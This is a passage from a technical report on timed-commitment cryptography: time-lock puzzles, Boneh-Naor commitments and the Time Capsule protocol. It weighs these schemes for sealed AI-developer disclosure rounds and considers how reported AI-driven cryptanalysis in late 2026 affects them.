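To hide a score of 47, the developer adds it to the last result, 71, and publishes the sum, 118, along with the starting number and the number of squarings. Anyone who does the ten squarings gets 71 and can subtract it from 118 to recover the score.

The developer needs to know the 71 in advance, and it can use its secret primes, 11 and 23, to calculate it with fewer steps. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. When divided by 253, the powers of 2 leave remainders that repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 steps. The developer can therefore replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by 220, which is 144. Since 144 = 128 + 16, it multiplies the remainders of 2¹²⁸ and 2¹⁶, which are 36 and 9. The product is 324, and 324 − 253 = 71.

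The shortcut saves almost no work here, but the developer's work barely grows as the puzzle gets longer. If N has 2,048 binary digits, the reduced exponent has at most 2,048, so the developer needs only a few thousand multiplications even if the solver has to do trillions of squarings. Anybody who can factor N can use the same shortcut, so the delay depends on nobody else finding its prime factors. Factoring 253 is easy, so a real puzzle uses primes hundreds of digits long.

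A real puzzle also hides a random key instead of the message. The developer encrypts the report with that key using an ordinary cipher, then adds the key to the final result of the squaring, just as the small version adds 47 to 71. This allows the report to be any length.

To set the delay, the developer chooses the number of squarings in the puzzle by multiplying the delay in seconds by the number of squarings the solver can do per second. At a million squarings per second, a 30-day puzzle needs about 2.6 trillion. A rival with a machine twice as fast could read the report after 15 days. Rivest and colleagues accepted this weakness because they thought the fastest machines available to intelligence agencies were only a few times faster than those consumers could buy.

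The calculation also has to start on time. If nobody begins work on a 30-day puzzle until day 20, it will open around day 50. Someone has to keep a computer running throughout, which is why Rivest and colleagues thought the method best suited to delays of less than a month. People do finish much longer puzzles. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* (2019), Rivest congratulated the solvers of one he had set in the 1990s.

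Rivest and colleagues preferred trusted agents when the exact date matters. Each agent publishes a new secret at a fixed time, such as every hour. The developer splits its key into shares and has each agent lock one share with a secret that the agent will publish on the release date. If any three of five shares can rebuild the key, the report stays sealed even if two agents are corrupt, and it still opens on time if two disappear. But three corrupt agents could open it early, whereas a time-lock puzzle doesn't depend on any agent's honesty.

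### Proof that the report will open

A reluctant developer could exploit the fact that nobody can tell what a time-lock puzzle contains until somebody has solved it. It could publish the hash of its real report next to a puzzle containing gibberish. If it liked how the round turned out, it would reveal the report, and nobody would bother to solve the puzzle. Otherwise it would refuse, and anyone who solved the puzzle would get only gibberish after a month of squaring.

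Boneh and Naor, in *Timed Commitments* (2000), closed this gap by building the puzzle into the commitment, so that both ways of opening it must give the same message. Anyone who receives a timed commitment can force it open within a set time, T, without its author's help, but even someone with thousands of machines has only a negligible chance of learning anything about the message within a shorter time, t.

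The difficulty is proving that the squaring will lead to the right result without making anyone do it. In Boneh and Naor's scheme, the author publishes checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 squarings and so on. For the chain of eight squarings in the table above, the checkpoints are 4, 16, 9 and 31. The power that turns 2 into one checkpoint also turns that checkpoint into the next. For example, raising 2 to the power 16 leaves a remainder of 9, and raising 9 to the power 16 leaves 31. Because the number of squarings doubles with each link, 40 links cover 2⁴⁰ squarings, or about 1.1 trillion.

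In a chain that long, the powers are far too large for a reader to check directly. The author, who can shrink them using the secret primes, proves each link through a short exchange:

1. The reader chooses a random number as a challenge and seals it in an ordinary commitment.
2. The author picks a secret random power, raises both 2 and the checkpoint to it, and sends the two results.
3. The reader reveals the challenge.
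4. The author multiplies the shrunken power by the challenge, adds its secret random power, and sends the total.
5. The reader uses the total to check both results from step 2.

The random power hides the shrunken one, so the reader learns nothing that would help solve the puzzle. An author who published a false checkpoint can pass only by guessing the challenge. Boneh and Naor put the chance of fooling the reader at no more than 1 in 128 per round. After ten rounds, that falls to 1 in 2⁷⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹. For chains of up to 2⁵⁰ squarings, the reader needs at most about 1,000 exponentiations, which is trivial for a computer.

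The author hides the message using the results just before the end of the chain. Each result supplies one binary digit, 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and the author flips each digit of the message where the matching digit from the chain is 1. In the small example, the results after seven, six and five squarings are 36, 236 and 81. These supply 0, 0 and 1, so the message 101 becomes 100.

To open the commitment, the author reveals the value at the start of that last stretch. Readers repeatedly square it until they reach the final checkpoint, recovering the message as they go. Matching the final checkpoint confirms that the revealed value is genuine. For a one-megabyte report, this takes about 8 million squarings, or 8 seconds at a million a second. If the author refuses, somebody has to do the long calculation, but that person can then publish the same value so that others can check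 the message in seconds.

The drawback of the checkpoints is that a solver can start from the next-to-last one, which gives the result halfway through the chain, and skip half the work. A developer that wants its report to stay sealed for 30 days therefore needs a chain that would take 60 days from the beginning.

Boneh and Naor suggested using timed commitments in sealed-bid auctions, where an auctioneer could show that it had counted every bid even if some bidders wanted to withdraw. A developer in a disclosure round would likewise be unable to back out after seeing its rivals' results. It could still seal gibberish, but it would have to decide to do so before reading any other report, and it could not open anything else when the round ended.

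With separate timed commitments, each report's delay would still start when that report was sealed. A developer sealing its report on October 2 could first read another developer's 30-day report sealed on September 1. If five developers refused to open their reports, somebody would have to run five month-long calculations. Doweck and Eyal's multi-party protocol addresses both problems by giving all the reports a single shared delay.

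## Sealing several reports together: the Time Capsule protocol

Doweck and Eyal define a multi-party timed commitment as three procedures. In the commit protocol, the participants exchange messages with the coordinator until each participant is bound to one message. The reveal function lets the coordinator recover all the messages after a delay. The participants choose the average length of this delay, τ, in advance, and it doesn't depend on the number of participants. The verify function lets anyone check that the recovered messages are the ones the participants committed to.

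The paper's own version is called Time Capsule. Suppose developers A, B and C have each finished a report and want to seal all three with an average delay of 30 days. The coordinator could be a standards body, an auditor or one of the three developers, because most of the guarantees hold even if the coordinator cheats and conspires with all but one of the developers. Each developer has a signing key, and the others already know its public half.

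The developers encrypt their reports with a shared public key. Normally, whoever creates a public key also holds the private key that undoes the encryption. In Time Capsule, nobody holds the private key at first, but it is weak enough for the coordinator to find with about a month of computing.

### A lock made from three random numbers

Each developer first sends the coordinator a random number, called a nonce. The coordinator combines the nonces in a Merkle tree, which hashes many items down to one value. It hashes each nonce, hashes A's and B's results together, and then hashes the combined value with C's result. The final hash is the seed for everything that follows.

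The coordinator sends each developer the seed and a short proof that the developer's nonce was used to compute it. A's proof consists of the hashes of B's and C's nonces. A hashes its own nonce, combines that hash with the other two and compares the result with the seed. If they differ, A leaves the round.

Each developer computes the same public key from the seed. The key consists of a prime p, a generator g and a number b. A generator is a number whose powers, divided by p, leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1. The developers look up p and g in a public table that lists a pair for each level of difficulty. They get b by expanding the seed into a long string of random-looking bits and taking the first segment that gives a number in the right range.

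The private key is the power a for which gᵃ leaves the remainder b. Finding a from b means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is slow for a large prime. Computing b from a is easy, so if the coordinator could choose b, it could pick a first, compute b, and read every report on arrival.

The nonces prevent this. As long as A's nonce is random, nobody can predict the seed before A sends it, so nobody can start solving early. A dishonest coordinator could still reorder the nonces to generate many seeds, hoping to hit a puzzle it has already solved. But a 512-bit prime allows more than 10¹⁵³ values of b, so a coordinator that had stored 10¹⁵ solved puzzles and tried 10¹⁵ seeds would have about a 10⁻¹²⁴ chance of a match.

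### The encryption with small numbers

Take p = 23 and g = 5, and suppose the seed gives b = 8. Developer A wants to seal the number 7. It picks a random number, 3, and computes two remainders after dividing by 23:

- 5³ = 125, which leaves 10
- 7 × 8³ = 3,584, which leaves 19

The encrypted message, or ciphertext, is the pair (10, 19). This method is known as ElGamal encryption.

To open it, the coordinator looks for the power of 5 that leaves 8:

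| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 5ᵃ | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 |

The private key is therefore 6. The coordinator raises the first half of the ciphertext, 10, to that power, and 10⁶ leaves 6. A used the same number to disguise its message, since 8³ also leaves 6. The two match because both powers leave the same remainder as 5¹⁸. Multiplying by 4 undoes a multiplication by 6, because 6 × 4 = 24 leaves 1. The coordinator therefore multiplies the second half of the ciphertext, 19, by 4 and gets 76, which leaves 7, A's message.

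If developer B seals the number 9 with the random number 4, its ciphertext is (4, 18). The same private key opens it, so one search is enough for any number of reports.

ElGamal encryption can only hide a number smaller than p, so a developer would encrypt a full report with an ordinary cipher and seal that cipher's key, as in a time-lock puzzle.

### Why the hashes come first

If the developers simply sent in their ciphertexts, C could copy A's report without reading it. An exact copy of (10, 19) would be easy to spot, but C can disguise it. Multiplying the first number by 5 and the second by 8 gives (4, 14), which is also an encryption of 7 but looks unrelated to A's ciphertext. C can also alter the message by doubling the second number, which gives (10, 15), an encryption of 14.

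To prevent this, each developer at first sends only a hash of its ciphertext, because C can't make a disguised copy of a ciphertext it hasn't seen. As with a hashed score, each developer adds a long random string to its message before encrypting it. The coordinator then sends everyone a list of the three hashes.

A dishonest coordinator could still let C submit A's hash as its own, so each developer checks that its hash appears exactly once in the list. If C had copied A's hash, A would find it twice and leave the round.

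A developer that is satisfied with the list signs it together with the seed and sends the coordinator its signature and ciphertext. The coordinator checks the signature and confirms that the ciphertext matches the hash on the list, so a developer can't swap in a different report at this point. The commit phase ends when the coordinator has a signature and a ciphertext from all three developers.

The signatures protect against a coordinator that changes the list. Suppose the coordinator gets A's ciphertext, makes a disguised copy for C, and replaces C's hash with the hash of the copy. The new list needs A's signature, but A has signed only the old one.

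### Opening and checking

Once it has found the private key, the coordinator decrypts the reports and publishes them with the key, the seed and the signatures. A reader can then check the result in four steps:

1. Compute the public key from the seed.
2. Check that the private key fits it. In the small example, this means checking that 5⁶ leaves 8.
3. Encrypt each report again and hash the results.
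4. Check that every developer signed the list of hashes that this produces.

If the coordinator had changed one letter of A's report, A's hash would be different and all three signatures would fail.

The third step has a practical gap. ElGamal encryption depends on a random number, and a reader who encrypts 7 with any number other than 3 won't get (10, 19). The paper's verification algorithm takes only the messages as input, so the reader wouldn't know which number to use. The simplest fix is to publish the ciphertexts too, so the reader can hash them directly and decrypt them with the private key.

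### Four guarantees

Doweck and Eyal require four properties of any multi-party timed commitment, and prove that Time Capsule has them.

Soundness means that the coordinator can't attribute a report to a developer that didn't commit to it. Because the developer signed both the list and the seed, the coordinator would need either a false report with the same hash as the real one or a forged signature. The coordinator's chance of success is provably at most the chance of finding two ciphertexts with the same hash plus twice the chance of forging a signature. Both chances are negligible with a good hash function and signature scheme.

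Frontrunning-resistance is the property that prevents matching. Its definition takes the form of a game in which an attacker controls the coordinator and every developer except A. The attacker names a report it might want to file, say one with a score of 47%, and two reports that A might file, with scores of 45% and 60%. A tosses a coin to choose between its two reports and commits to one. The attacker wins if the 47% report appears when A has filed 45%, or stays out when A has filed 60%. It can win half the time by guessing, and the protocol is secure if no attacker can do noticeably better. (A second game covers the order of the messages, which matters more for financial trades than for reports that open together.)

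The attacker has to settle the list of hashes while all it has from A is a hash, which reveals nothing useful about the score. A signs the list before the attacker receives A's ciphertext, so the attacker would have to forge A's signature to change the list after that. The proof shows that the attacker's chance of winning the ordering game is at most the sum of one half, the chance of working back from a hash to its input, and half the chance of forging a signature. The argument for the 47% report is similar.

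The game doesn't account for an attacker that wrecks rounds selectively, because the attacker wins only if the round produces a valid result. Suppose the attacker always files 47%, and wrecks the round whenever it discovers that A has filed 60%. It wins only half the time, so by this definition it has no advantage, even though readers would only ever see its 47% next to A's 45%.

Time-lock is meant to stop the attacker from reading A's report early enough to do this. It requires that, if at least one developer follows the protocol, the average time before anyone can read that developer's report is at least τ. The proof shows that the puzzle is essentially as hard as a random discrete logarithm problem of the same size, because b comes from a seed that nobody could control. It assumes that having many puzzles to choose from doesn't make solving one noticeably easier. It also assumes the participants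 know how much computing power the solver has, which is doubtful when the participants are AI developers.

Ensured output means a coordinator that follows the protocol will produce a valid result after an average time of τ. The coordinator has already checked every signature and matched every ciphertext to its hash, so it only has to find the private key. Unlike the other three properties, this one depends on an honest coordinator.

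### A new prime for every round

The public table of primes is a serious weakness in the basic protocol. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a study of the encryption used by websites and private networks, shows why. Most web servers that supported an outdated, weak form of encryption shared one of two 512-bit primes. After seven days of preparatory calculations for each prime, the researchers could find any discrete logarithm for that prime in about 70 seconds.

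If a disclosure round used a prime from a public table, a rival could do the preparation before the round began. A puzzle meant to last a week might then take about a minute. Doweck and Eyal point out that the participants could choose a harder puzzle to allow for this. But the participants would have to know whether anyone had prepared, because a puzzle that takes a prepared solver 30 days would take an unprepared coordinator far longer.

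Their better solution is a variant in which the seed determines all three parts of the public key. The developers take a candidate for p from the stretched seed and keep it only if p and (p − 1)/2 are both prime, as with 23 and 11. Such primes are called safe primes, and they prevent a solver from splitting the puzzle into several much smaller ones. The developers then draw g and b from the next bits in the same way. Since every developer starts from the same seed, they all get the same key.

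There are more than 10¹⁴⁸ safe primes of 512 bits, so an attacker has practically no chance of having prepared for the one used in a round. The attacker also can't start preparing for that prime until the seed exists, and by then the round has begun.

The variant assumes that preparation helps only with a particular prime and generator, an assumption Doweck and Eyal base on the methods known to them. For the fastest of these methods, the number field sieve, the generator makes little difference. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* explains that the first three of the sieve's four stages, which make up most of the work, depend only on the prime. Changing only the generator would therefore add almost no protection. The variant is still safe against this kind of preparation because it also changes the prime.

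### An average delay that starts early

The delay in Time Capsule is only an average. If the coordinator tried possible keys one at a time, a puzzle that averages 30 days could take anywhere from a moment to 60 days. One round in ten would open within six days, and one in ten would take more than 54 days.

Doweck and Eyal couldn't calculate the full range of solving times for faster methods, but they expect most times to fall closer to the average than with slower methods, because faster methods have to complete several preparatory steps before they can find the key. The 512-bit experiment supports this, since the preparation took a week and the last stage varied only between 34 and 206 seconds.

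But the average can go out of date. The same preparation took slightly over a week in 2015 and about two days with 2017 hardware and software. New mathematics could shorten it further, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* describes concern among leading cryptographers about what AI might find. Developers would have to set the difficulty again for each round.

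The delay also starts earlier than a participant might expect, because the coordinator can begin solving as soon as it has the seed, before it has any hashes or ciphertexts. If the developers then take five days to exchange and sign everything, their reports stay sealed for only about 25 days after the commit phase ends.

If a coordinator found the key early by luck, it would have nothing to decrypt until the ciphertexts arrived, and by then every developer's hash would be on the list. It could read A's report sooner than planned, but it couldn't use that information to change C's report.

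### One developer can stop the round

The early start matters more if one developer is slow on purpose. Suppose C is working with the coordinator:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The coordinator sends out the seed and starts solving |
| 2 | The list contains all three hashes |
| 3 | A and B send their signatures and ciphertexts, but C makes excuses |
| 30 | The coordinator finds the key and shows C the other two reports |
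| 31 | C signs if it likes the comparison, and otherwise drops out |

C can't change its report, because A and B have signed a list that contains its hash. But C can read its rivals' reports and then decide whether the round produces a result, which cryptographers call selective abort. If C drops out, it and the coordinator have read everything, but the public gets nothing because the verify function needs all three signatures.

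In ordinary auctions with sealed commitments, "any bidder can stall the auction by withholding their opening", according to *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025). Time Capsule prevents participants from stalling after the commit phase, but any of them can still stall before that phase ends. This is because Doweck and Eyal chose not to rely on synchrony, the assumption that messages arrive within a known time. Without that assumption, nobody can tell a participant that has quit from one with a slow connection, so the protocol has no deadline and may wait forever.

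C can stop the round without the coordinator's help by refusing to send a hash or by claiming that it found its hash on the list twice. With that help, it can also submit a copy of A's hash to drive A out. Outsiders would see two identical hashes and couldn't tell who had copied whom.

A failed round leaves A and B with a problem similar to one Doweck and Eyal describe in Capsule Chain, a blockchain based on their protocol. In Capsule Chain, computers called miners compete to collect users' encrypted transactions and open them. If a transaction doesn't make it into the chain, its author can't tell whether the miner has already decrypted it. She might want to resubmit it if it is still secret, and change it if it isn't. Doweck and Eyal leave this decision outside the scope of their paper.

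A and B would face the same uncertainty, which would grow with time. Even if the coordinator hasn't found the key when the round fails, it has their ciphertexts and can keep working on the puzzle. If A enters the same report in a second round, C might read the copy from the first round before committing to its own report in the second. To be safe, A and B would have to finish the second commit phase before anyone could have solved the first puzzle, or publish their reports.

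### A coordinator that doesn't publish

The developers send their ciphertexts only to the coordinator. If the coordinator solves the puzzle and doesn't share the result, nobody else can open the round. B knows the seed, so it could find the private key on its own, but it holds only its own ciphertext.

Because the delay is only an average, a coordinator that refuses to publish can also blame a long search. If nothing has appeared by day 45 of a 30-day round, the coordinator may have refused, or its search may still be running. It may also have gone out of business or lost the files. Ensured output covers none of these cases, because it applies only to a coordinator that does its job.

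A developer can publish its own report whatever the coordinator does. To prove that this is the report it sealed, it must also reveal the random number it used for the encryption, so that readers can reproduce the ciphertext and match its hash to the signed list. A developer that dislikes the comparison with its rivals would have no reason to do this.

### What a disclosure round must add

The first addition is a short deadline for the commit phase. The developers would finish their reports before the coordinator issued the seed, and would then have, say, two days to send their hashes, signatures and ciphertexts. With an average delay of 30 days, a coordinator that tried keys one at a time would have a 1 in 30 chance of finding the right one before the deadline. If the delay came from a method with a more predictable solving time, the coordinator would need to be about 15 times as fast as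 the developers had assumed to beat the deadline.

A deadline brings back the assumption that Doweck and Eyal avoided, because a developer whose connection failed just before it would miss the round. Networks also can't enforce a deadline exactly. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) measures two gaps: how long before the deadline an honest user must submit to be sure of getting in, and how long after it a dishonest user can still get a bid accepted. In auctions on fast-moving blockchains, these gaps can decide who wins. In a month-long disclosure round, a late entrant would gain little from an extra minute, because the other reports would still be sealed.

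The ciphertexts also need to be public, so that anyone can run the search and the coordinator can neither hide the result nor lose the files. The drawback is that rivals can run the search too, and some of them have a lot of computing power.

Publishing the ciphertexts in a separate step would be safer. In the original protocol, each developer sends its signature and ciphertext together, so the coordinator can already have A's encrypted report when C refuses to sign. Instead, the developers could all sign the list first and release their ciphertexts only after every signature was public. If C refused to sign, the round would stop before anyone had sent an encrypted report.

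C could still sign and then withhold its ciphertext, in which case the round should go ahead without C. A reader could check A's and B's ciphertexts against the signed list as before, and would see that C had committed to a report and failed to deliver it. The verify function would have to accept an incomplete set of reports, which the original doesn't. C would escape disclosure, but if the deadline was short enough, it would have had to decide before it could read the other reports.

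Each developer should also sign its hash when submitting it and put its name inside the sealed file, as with a single hashed report. Readers could then settle a dispute over two identical hashes when the reports opened, so A wouldn't have to leave the round to protect itself.

### Other ways to share a delay

*Riggs*, by Tyagi, Arun and colleagues, describes an auction system that already has several of these features. Each bidder posts a timed commitment to a public blockchain. When bidding closes, bidders open their own commitments, and anyone may then force open the rest. The auction ends fairly even if all the bidders disappear after posting, or if all but one conspire to discover the last one's bid.

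Bidders in Riggs don't have to wait for one another, so no bidder can stall the others by staying silent. Each bidder also needs to get only one message through. If bidders had to come back to open their bids, a rival might knock one offline at that moment. But Riggs assumes that nobody can keep a bidder's message off the blockchain. A disclosure round would likewise need a public place where no coordinator or rival could block a post.

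Riggs, however, replaces the single shared search with a separate long calculation for each abandoned bid. The extra computation is minor for three developers, but the timing is a bigger problem, because somebody would have to start the calculation for every report at the beginning, in case its author later refused to open it.

In Time Capsule, many computers can share the search and finish sooner. Doweck and Eyal left open whether their protocol could use a sequential puzzle instead, such as repeated squaring. *Delay Encryption*, by Burdges and De Feo, describes a sequential design that still needs only one calculation for each round of messages. A round begins with the announcement of an unpredictable string, the session identifier. Anyone can immediately encrypt a message to that session, and anyone can start the slow calculation that turns the identifier into a key for all the messages.

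| | Time Capsule | Riggs | Delay Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each developer sends | Nonce, then hash, then signature and ciphertext | One commitment | One ciphertext |
| Long calculations needed if three developers refuse to open | One | Three | One |
| Can many computers share the search for one key? | Yes | No | No |
| Main requirement | Every participant responds | A public ledger that nobody can block | A trusted setup |

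Delay Encryption's main drawback is its trusted setup. Before the first round, somebody has to generate the system's public numbers, and the delay is reliable only if nobody keeps the secrets used to make them. Burdges and De Feo show how several parties could generate the numbers together, and the same numbers can serve for many rounds. Rival developers might accept a setup in which each of them took part.

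Delay Encryption alone also wouldn't prevent copying. Its security definition covers attempts to read a ciphertext early, but it doesn't rule out altering a ciphertext or resubmitting it under another name. Developers that adopted it would still need to exchange hashes and sign the list before posting their ciphertexts.

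## What enforces the release date when the participants are AI developers

A puzzle can keep a report sealed until its release date only if nobody can solve it much faster than its designers expected. That is hard to guarantee with AI developers, who own some of the world's largest computers, use AI to find new mathematics, and keep some of their findings secret. They could instead rely on a group of organizations that releases a decryption key on schedule, or on a custodian that holds the reports and publishes them on an agreed day.

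### A month-long puzzle solved in 43 minutes

Doweck and Eyal assume that each participant has "a known parallel computational power", and they base the difficulty of the Time Capsule puzzle on that assumption. They write in their abstract that "no party has an advantage in solving the puzzle", meaning that nobody starts out with the private key. A participant with more computers than the others expected can still solve the puzzle sooner.

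Suppose the coordinator is a standards body with one server containing eight AI chips, and the developers choose a puzzle that this server will solve in 30 days. A developer that can spare 8,000 such chips has 1,000 times as much computing power, so it could solve the puzzle in about 43 minutes if the search divides perfectly among them. This would cost no more than using the server, because both take 5,760 chip-hours, or about $17,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

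It is optimistic to assume that the work divides perfectly among machines. The number field sieve has a linear-algebra stage in which the machines must keep exchanging data, so adding more helps less. Even if a tenth of the work couldn't be shared at all, the developer would need just over three days, still far less than a month.

Factoring large numbers uses a version of the same sieve, and recent factoring records suggest how much computing power a developer has to spare. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle chips to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. The previous record, set 16 days earlier, was for a number ten digits shorter. As Scientific American noted of that earlier record, the numbers that protect real systems are much bigger. But a Time Capsule puzzle has to be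 small enough for somebody to solve in a month, so this kind of effort could solve it.

The developers could instead set the puzzle's difficulty for the most powerful company. But a puzzle that takes that company 30 days would take a coordinator with a thousandth of its power 30,000 days, or about 82 years. In practice, the reports would then open only if the most powerful company chose to open them.

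A developer that could read other reports early still couldn't change a report it had already committed to, but even a short deadline would no longer prevent selective abort. Suppose A and B post their encrypted reports at noon and C has until midnight to post its own. C could open both by 12:43 and spend the next eleven hours deciding whether to withhold its report and claim a technical fault.

### Faster chips

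Extra machines don't speed up repeated squaring, but a faster machine does.

How long a puzzle lasts can depend heavily on the machine used to solve it. The puzzle Rivest set in 1999 required about 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to last 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. A team led by Simon Peffers took only about two months, roughly 21 times as fast, using a chip whose circuits it could rearrange for the task. Peffers's team would have solved a puzzle set to take 30 days on Fabrot's processor in about a day and a half, less than the two days that a disclosure round might allow for committing.

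AI chips would not give a developer the same advantage, because they do many small multiplications at once, whereas a squaring puzzle requires large multiplications done one after another. A developer would have to build or buy special hardware, and some developers design their own chips. The participants could narrow the gap by timing the puzzle on the fastest hardware they could find and giving the coordinator the same machine. A secret advantage of 1,000 times would then be implausible. An advantage of two or three times would still be plausible, but a 30-day puzzle could still work because solving it would take at least 10 days.

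### What the December 2026 disclosures say

A new mathematical method could shorten the delay far more than new hardware, and a developer that found one wouldn't have to tell anybody.

On December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects government ones, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a press release quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency said that frontier AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat".

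Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming won't remove them. The companies said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute, but did not name the affected systems. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

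For a disclosure round, the secrecy about these weaknesses matters more than the weaknesses themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most likely participants, know which systems are weak, and a third developer may not. If they agreed to a particular timed scheme, the third developer couldn't tell whether they trusted the scheme or knew how to open it early. They might be unable to reassure the third developer without revealing what they had found.

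RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of factoring. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made 1,024-bit RSA keys easier to factor and their signatures easier to forge. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Factoring would also defeat a squaring puzzle, so the puzzle should use at least 2,048 bits too.

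### What outsiders infer

Most outside guesses about the December findings concern elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography also relies on discrete logarithms, but it replaces the multiplication of remainders with the addition of points on a curve. This allows much shorter keys, commonly 256 bits. P-256 and Curve25519 are two popular curves of that size.

The main evidence is a list in the NSA's guidance of algorithms outside the agency's approved suites that operators should look for. The examples include elliptic curves other than two larger ones, outdated versions of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and pairing-based cryptography. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He pointed out that the list omits RSA, which the agency accepts as a temporary measure. He also suggested that an attack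 might be so expensive that few organizations could afford it, which would explain the word "widespread".

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense and that other things were safe for now. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes him but stresses that no public paper describes an attack. Wang (2026) speculates in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the NSA knew of the weakness long ago.

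The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each broad kind, so leaving one out doesn't mean that it is insecure. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed, and his warning covered RSA as well as elliptic curves. He advised organizations to assume that anything using either could be at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

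Rumors about RSA had already circulated in November. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on November 30 that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. The day before, *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026) had found no published method and no demonstration on a real-size key. A weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves is therefore the best guess. A method for factoring 2,048-bit RSA keys looks unlikely, though neither company has ruled it out.

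### What each puzzle depends on

If the weakness affects only elliptic curves, Time Capsule's puzzle is safe, because it uses discrete logarithms modulo a prime. Its signatures might still be vulnerable, because many common signature schemes use 256-bit curves. A coordinator that could forge A's signature could change the list of hashes after receiving A's ciphertext. The developers could avoid this by signing with ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, or with a scheme that uses only hashes.

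Doweck and Eyal left open whether their puzzle could use elliptic curves instead. Elliptic curves now look unattractive because the developers would have to set the puzzle's difficulty without knowing how quickly Anthropic or OpenAI could solve it.

Time-lock puzzles built on squaring and Boneh and Naor's timed commitments both depend on factoring being hard and on trusting whoever chose the two secret primes. That trust is a problem if several developers want to share one setup. *Efficient CCA Timed Commitments in Class Groups* replaces the product of two primes with a class group, a mathematical structure that anyone can generate from public random numbers. Knowing the group's size would provide a shortcut for opening the puzzle, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute it on an ordinary computer. These puzzles can also be combined, so the sequential computation hardly grows with the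 number of participants. Doweck and Eyal object that combined puzzles can hold only a limited amount of data. That matters for thousands of users with long messages, but five developers would need to seal only five 256-bit keys.

A large quantum computer could break all of these puzzles. An obvious place to look for a replacement is lattice cryptography, the main basis for the new standards, which uses problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. *Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices* (Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang, 2024) shows how to build one. If solving the puzzle takes T steps, the work of creating it grows roughly with the square root of T, so a puzzle of 2.6 trillion steps would take its creator some multiple of 1.6 million steps. The design is theoretical, and it still needs a separate calculation that extra machines can't speed up. The same year, Peikert and Tang broke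 the assumption behind an earlier lattice-based proposal for proving that somebody has done a long sequential calculation.

AI is also making progress on attacking lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find a better attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme. The attack reduced the estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a separate Anthropic result, published just before the NSA's advisory, weakened the mathematics behind two of NIST's lattice standards without producing a practical attack. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

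Hashes have resisted attack better. Anthropic's July work improved attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than a factor of ten. A tenfold improvement removes a little over 3 bits of security, and a 512-bit hash has hundreds of bits to spare. A disclosure round relies on hashes to prevent developers from changing their sealed reports, so they still couldn't change them even if a new method opened every puzzle on the first day.

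A developer can also build the delay from hashes. A developer with 1,000 processors gives each one a random starting number and has it hash that number over and over for 43 minutes. The developer then publishes the first starting number and locks each later one with the final result of the chain before it. The final result of the last chain unlocks the report. The developer can run all 1,000 chains at once because it chose the starting numbers, but a solver has to run them one after another, which takes about 30 days on the same kind of processor.

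Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan proved in *Time-Lock Puzzles in the Random Oracle Model* (2011) that whoever creates a puzzle using only an idealized hash function must spend at least as much total processor time making it as it takes to solve. Sealing a message for a month therefore takes at least a month of processor time, which would be a serious drawback for most people but is trivial for an AI developer.

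| Scheme | What keeps the report sealed | What could open it early |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring puzzle | Factoring and sequential work | A factoring method or faster chips |
| Time Capsule | Discrete logarithms modulo a prime | A better method or more computers |
| Class-group puzzle | The unknown size of a class group | A way to compute the size, or faster chips |
| Delay Encryption | Pairings and related maps between elliptic curves | A weakness in either, or faster chips |
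| Lattice puzzle | A lattice problem and sequential work | A better lattice method or faster chips |
| Chain of hashes | Sequential hashing | Faster chips |

A chain of hashes shares two drawbacks with an ordinary time-lock puzzle. Solving it may produce only gibberish, and each report needs its own chain. It is still the safest of these puzzles for developers who worry that unpublished mathematics could let someone solve one early.

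### Keys that a group releases on schedule

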